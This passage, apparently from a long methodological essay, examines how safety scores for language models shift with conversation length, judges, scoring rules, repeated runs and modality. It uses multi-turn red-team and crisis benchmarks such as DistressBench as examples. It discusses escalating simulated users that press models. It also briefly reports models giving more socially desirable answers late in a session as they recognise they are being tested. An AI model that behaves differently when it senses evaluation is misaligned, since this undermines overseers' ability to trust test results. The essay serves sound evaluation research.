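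Instructions can matter as much as the number of turns. Claude Opus 5 scored 90% in self-harm conversations with the safety instructions on claude.ai, compared with 69% on the API. The gap between single requests and conversations was 10 points on claude.ai and 30 on the API. The instructions may not account for all of this difference, because the model always reasons before replying on claude.ai, while the API score averages runs with and without reasoning. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for multi-turn tests, reports a larger difference for Qwen-3.6-27B used with a system that retrieves passages from earlier conversations. The model scored 23% on a personalisation test with the system's own final prompt and 74% with a standard one.

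A simulated user may happen to press one model harder than another. Zheng and colleagues limited this by fixing the sequence of moves in advance, for example an objection followed by an explanation, and having Gemini 3 Flash word each move to fit the conversation. Most annotators found the wording natural in 82% of the messages they checked.

Changing the judges can affect scores almost as much as a published effect of interaction length. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations with users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised the checklists of what a good reply should contain. The models satisfied 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn tasks and 68.5% in multi-turn tasks, nearly all of which had three user messages. Replacing the three judges with three others lowered scores by 4.5 points on average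 but hardly changed the models' order. An evaluator who used one panel for single-turn tasks and the other for multi-turn tasks could therefore create or hide a gap of about 4.5 points.

Missing replies can reverse a comparison. In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Fable 5 scored 69.4% when empty replies counted as zero. On the 668 tasks that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, with 72.6% against 74.9%. Rein and colleagues traced the empty replies to content filtering by the service. The first comparison reflects what users receive, including empty replies, while the second measures only the quality of the answers.

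### Last, best, worst or average reply

Suppose a customer asks a phone company's assistant why a bill has gone up, and a judge scores the assistant's five replies 9, 10, 4, 8 and 6 out of 10. The company counts a score of 7 or more as a pass.

| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply | 6 | fail |
| Best reply | 10 | pass |
| Worst reply | 4 | fail |
| Average | 7.4 | pass |

Length also affects each rule differently, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. If each reply independently has a 90% chance of passing, going from one reply to five lowers the pass rate to 59% when the worst reply counts and raises it to nearly 100% when the best one does. The expected score stays at 90% when only the last reply counts or when all five are averaged.

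Published benchmarks use different rules to combine scores across instructions and turns, and *UniDial-EvalKit* shows that the choice of rule can greatly change the results. On a test where models must follow several instructions in each turn, GPT-5.4 scored 55% and GLM-5 scored 7% when only the worst-followed instruction in the worst turn counted. When only the best-followed instruction in the best turn counted, they scored 100% and 95%, which cut GPT-5.4's lead from 48 points to 5. The models' order was mostly stable across rules.

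In *DistressBench*, whether single-turn or multi-turn tasks look harder could depend on the scoring rule. The published scores count only what the last reply contains, and multi-turn tasks score 6 points lower than single-turn ones. On a sample of 41 multi-turn tasks, Rein and colleagues also tried giving credit for anything that appeared in any reply. This changed 193 of 1,500 judgements from unmet to met and 9 from met to unmet, a net gain of 12 points. Multi-turn tasks would therefore probably score higher than single-turn ones under this rule, although the sample covers four models and the count ignores the criteria's weights.

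Rein and colleagues argue that an action missing from the last reply doesn't help the user. That is reasonable if the user's situation has changed, but the user can still see a crisis number from the second reply after receiving the third. They don't attribute the 6-point gap to interaction length, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder and have more demanding checklists.

The right way to combine several replies into one score depends on what the score is for. Using the worst reply is sensible if one dangerous answer is enough to cause harm, and using the last is sensible if the user will keep only the final version of a program. The best reply suits a user who can recognise a correct answer. An average describes the typical reply, but it can hide a single serious failure.

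Publishing a score for every reply would let readers apply any of these rules, provided the individual scores are reliable. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of each reply in a conversation. The clinicians' agreement was barely above chance (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.64 for the checklist on the last reply, so the team dropped the ratings. Automatic scoring of single replies worked better in one respect in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), where the average of the reply scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But the judge received only the user's latest message with each reply, so it could miss a reply that was dangerous because of something the user had written earlier.

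### When the ranking changes

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that a short test doesn't always identify the model that does best on a longer one, because a longer test can lower some models' scores more than others'. The benchmark tested 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 conversations with four user messages each. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each single reply or whole conversation from −2 (clearly helps with a risky plan) to 2 (safe and helpful). The table shows results for five of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

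| Model | Single-turn score | Rank | Multi-turn score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 (1.05 to 1.22) | 1 | 0.65 (0.38 to 0.91) | joint 3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.96) | 2 | 0.08 (−0.20 to 0.36) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 (0.61 to 0.80) | 3 | −0.22 (−0.50 to 0.07) | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 (0.59 to 0.80) | 4 | 0.77 (0.50 to 1.03) | 2 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.58) | 6 | 1.31 (1.06 to 1.54) | 1 |

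The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GLM-4-32B moved from sixth place to first.

Chance in the selection of items explains little of GLM-4-32B's rise from sixth place in the single-turn test to first in the multi-turn test. Its multi-turn interval lies above every other model's, and its single-turn interval lies far below the leader's. Chance could easily have moved it from sixth to fifth, and the order of the four models behind it in the multi-turn test is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if both tests measured the same thing, the 13 models' scores would correlate at about 0.98 despite the random choice of items, but the actual correlation is 0.76. How far this applies to other models is much less certain, because with only 13 models, a rank correlation of 0.73 is compatible with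 a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

The intervals don't account for errors by the judge. One person rescored 150 replies and conversations and agreed with the judge on 73% of them. The judge was stricter in 38 of the 40 disagreements. This sample contained no GLM models, but GLM-4-32B and the smaller GLM-4-9B had the largest score increases between the tests. Their scores may have risen only because the judge is biased towards how they handle a conversation. The two tests also contain different situations, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the difference in scores to adding turns.

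The evidence for some apparent rank changes is much weaker. In Anthropic's self-harm tests on the API, Claude Mythos 5 had the best score of five models on single requests (99.7%) and the worst in conversations (54%). Claude Opus 5 had the best conversation score (69%), but the margins of error are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 9 for Opus 5, so even the 15-point gap between first and last could be chance. Rein and colleagues handle such uncertainty well by reporting 12 bands of models instead of 25 ranks, because they could reliably separate only 11 of the 24 pairs of models adjacent in rank.

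### Dependence between runs

The twelve election scenarios, each run ten times, are not 120 independent items. If a model falls for the voice-cloning scenario once, it will probably fall for it again, so the tenth run adds less information than a new scenario would. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the average. With m runs per scenario and a correlation r between runs of the same scenario,

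design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Anthropic doesn't publish r for this test. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 120 conversations carry about as much information as 120/5.5 ≈ 22 independent ones. For a score of 91%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to about 12.

The published margins appear to ignore the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Anthropic gives ±5 points for Claude Opus 5 on claude.ai, which fits 120 independent conversations, and ±4 on the API, which fits 240 (120 with reasoning and 120 without). But both sets of conversations repeat the same twelve scenarios. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of r = 0.5, doubling the runs raises the effective sample size only from 22 to 23, and further runs can never raise it above 12/0.5 = 24.

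Measured correlations are often higher than 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports 0.50 to 0.93 on one test set for models that repeatedly judge the same answer, so ten ratings give as much information as between one and two independent ones. The election runs may be less correlated because the personas and lengths varied. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size of 120 runs would be 63.

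Results for each scenario would show whether the failures were concentrated or spread out, which the overall pass rate cannot show. A 91% pass rate in 120 conversations means about 11 failures. If ten of them came from one scenario, the model has a specific weakness and the runs are highly correlated. If eleven scenarios each failed once, the model has a small general failure rate and the runs are close to independent.

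Results also depend on the unit that the evaluator counts. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the card. Kaur also argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. By the same reasoning, a conversation with fifty replies is one trial. None of the nine public safety reports that Kaur reviewed gave the information needed to correct for this dependence.

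Adding judges has the same limits as adding runs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The same formula gives an average correlation of about 0.44.

### Whether the scores measure the same trait

Even precise scores from the same items may not be comparable. A spoken maths test measures maths ability and listening together, so a model can do badly on it for a reason that has nothing to do with maths. Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it across two settings if models with the same level of the trait can expect the same score in both. In a simple form,

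score = a + b × trait + chance error

where a and b must be the same in both settings. If only a changes, every model's score shifts by the same amount. The differences between models remain comparable, but the levels don't. The second panel of judges in *DistressBench* came close to this, with lower scores in nearly the same order. If b changes, the gaps between models grow or shrink too. The formula fails altogether if a second trait, such as the ability to read small type, affects the score in only one setting.

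According to *Position* (2025), psychologists usually check for invariance to find out whether a test is biased against a group of people, and evaluators can't assume it holds between language models either. It can fail when models answer questionnaires designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and in which translating an item changed its score by 5% to 20%. In another of these studies, the models' answers became more socially desirable as they answered more items, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. An item that appears late in a long session therefore partly measures how well the model has recognised that it is taking a test.

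An evaluator can look for such problems by checking whether the same items are hard in both settings, and whether models that score equally in one also score equally in the other. The transcript checks used for speech and for text in images are a more direct test.

### A crossed and paired design

In a crossed design, every model attempts every item in every setting, with several runs of each. The evaluator can then split a score into parts:

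score = overall average + model + setting + (model × setting) + run

The "setting" part is the average effect across all models. The "model × setting" part is how much that effect differs between models, which is what changes rankings. Two settings can also interact, as when images do more harm in long runs. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) uses this method to study how models label tweets, with 7 models, 12 versions of the task and 3 runs of each, giving 252 estimates for every outcome.

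Crossing gets expensive quickly. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, with 398 tasks, took almost 24,000 runs. A smaller design could still answer a narrow question, such as what length does to Claude Opus 5's behaviour on elections. Each scenario would have four versions:

1. The user makes the whole request in one message.
2. The user sends the messages of a scripted conversation all at once.
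3. The user sends the same messages one at a time.
4. A simulated user pursues the same aim and escalates in response to the replies.

The same judge would score the last reply in every version. Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show the effect of the wording, comparing 2 and 3 would show the effect of spreading the messages over multiple turns, and comparing 3 and 4 would show the effect of an adaptive, more insistent user. A fifth version, with neutral conversation before the request, would show whether length matters when the earlier messages don't pressure the model.

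Adding scenarios provides more information than adding runs of the same scenarios. If results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, 120 conversations are equivalent to about 22 independent ones when they come from 12 scenarios, 60 when they come from 40, and 120 when each has its own scenario. However, experts have to write the extra scenarios, whereas extra runs need only computing time.

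The analysis should be paired too. The evaluator averages the runs of each scenario in two versions, takes the difference, and treats the scenarios as the sample. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true effect that such a test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s / √n

n is the number of scenarios, s is the standard deviation of their differences, and the two t values come from a standard table. If s is 20 points, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is about 18 points with 12 scenarios and 9 points with 40. So even a perfectly paired test with the original 12 scenarios could easily miss an effect as large as the one the election scores seem to show.

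### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each kind of harm, most of them statistical. For comparisons between lengths and modalities, a shorter list covers the main problems:

- the model version, and whether it reasoned before replying;
- exactly what the model received, including the system prompt, the place of the instructions, and whether speech arrived as sound or as a transcript (for text in images, also the font and size, which can change scores considerably);
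- who or what played the user, with its instructions;
- the number of user messages, replies and tokens;
- every limit and stopping rule, and how many runs each one ended;
- the judge, and how often it agreed with people in each setting;
- the rule for combining replies, with the separate scores if they are reliable;
- the number of distinct items, the runs per item, and a margin of error that accounts for repeated runs.

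Evaluators already have most of this information, yet published results often omit even the token limit. The results for each item are the most useful addition, because other researchers can use them to calculate the correlation between runs and apply a different scoring rule.

### One standard setting or a curve

A single standard setting costs little to run, allows comparisons over several years, and stops developers from picking the length or budget that suits their model. Multi-turn tests currently differ in what they score, who judges and how they combine the replies, and *UniDial-EvalKit* was built to give them common rules.

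Using the same setting for every model may still favour some of them. In the main tests with *UniDial-EvalKit*, nearly every benchmark capped replies at 1,024 tokens. On the instruction-following test, the four models that didn't reason before answering scored between 65% and 75%, while four of the five that did scored 34% or less. The cap may well have cut off the reasoning models before they could answer. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since turning on reasoning lowered Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 67% to 51% even with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

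McFadyen and colleagues recommend instead plotting scores as a curve over many budgets. For dangerous abilities, the high end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end indicates what someone with little money could. Comparing two models' curves also shows where their ranking changes, which a single score for each model can't show.

Curves need long runs, are harder to summarise in a law or a purchasing decision, and give a developer many points from which to pick a flattering one. Fixing one point in advance as the headline score would remove most of that freedom while keeping the rest of the curve available.

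Plotting scores as a curve works well for interaction length, because evaluators can usually estimate the results of shorter runs from long ones. Text, images and speech have no natural order and each needs its own runs, so a small table of paired scores is the practical equivalent for modality.
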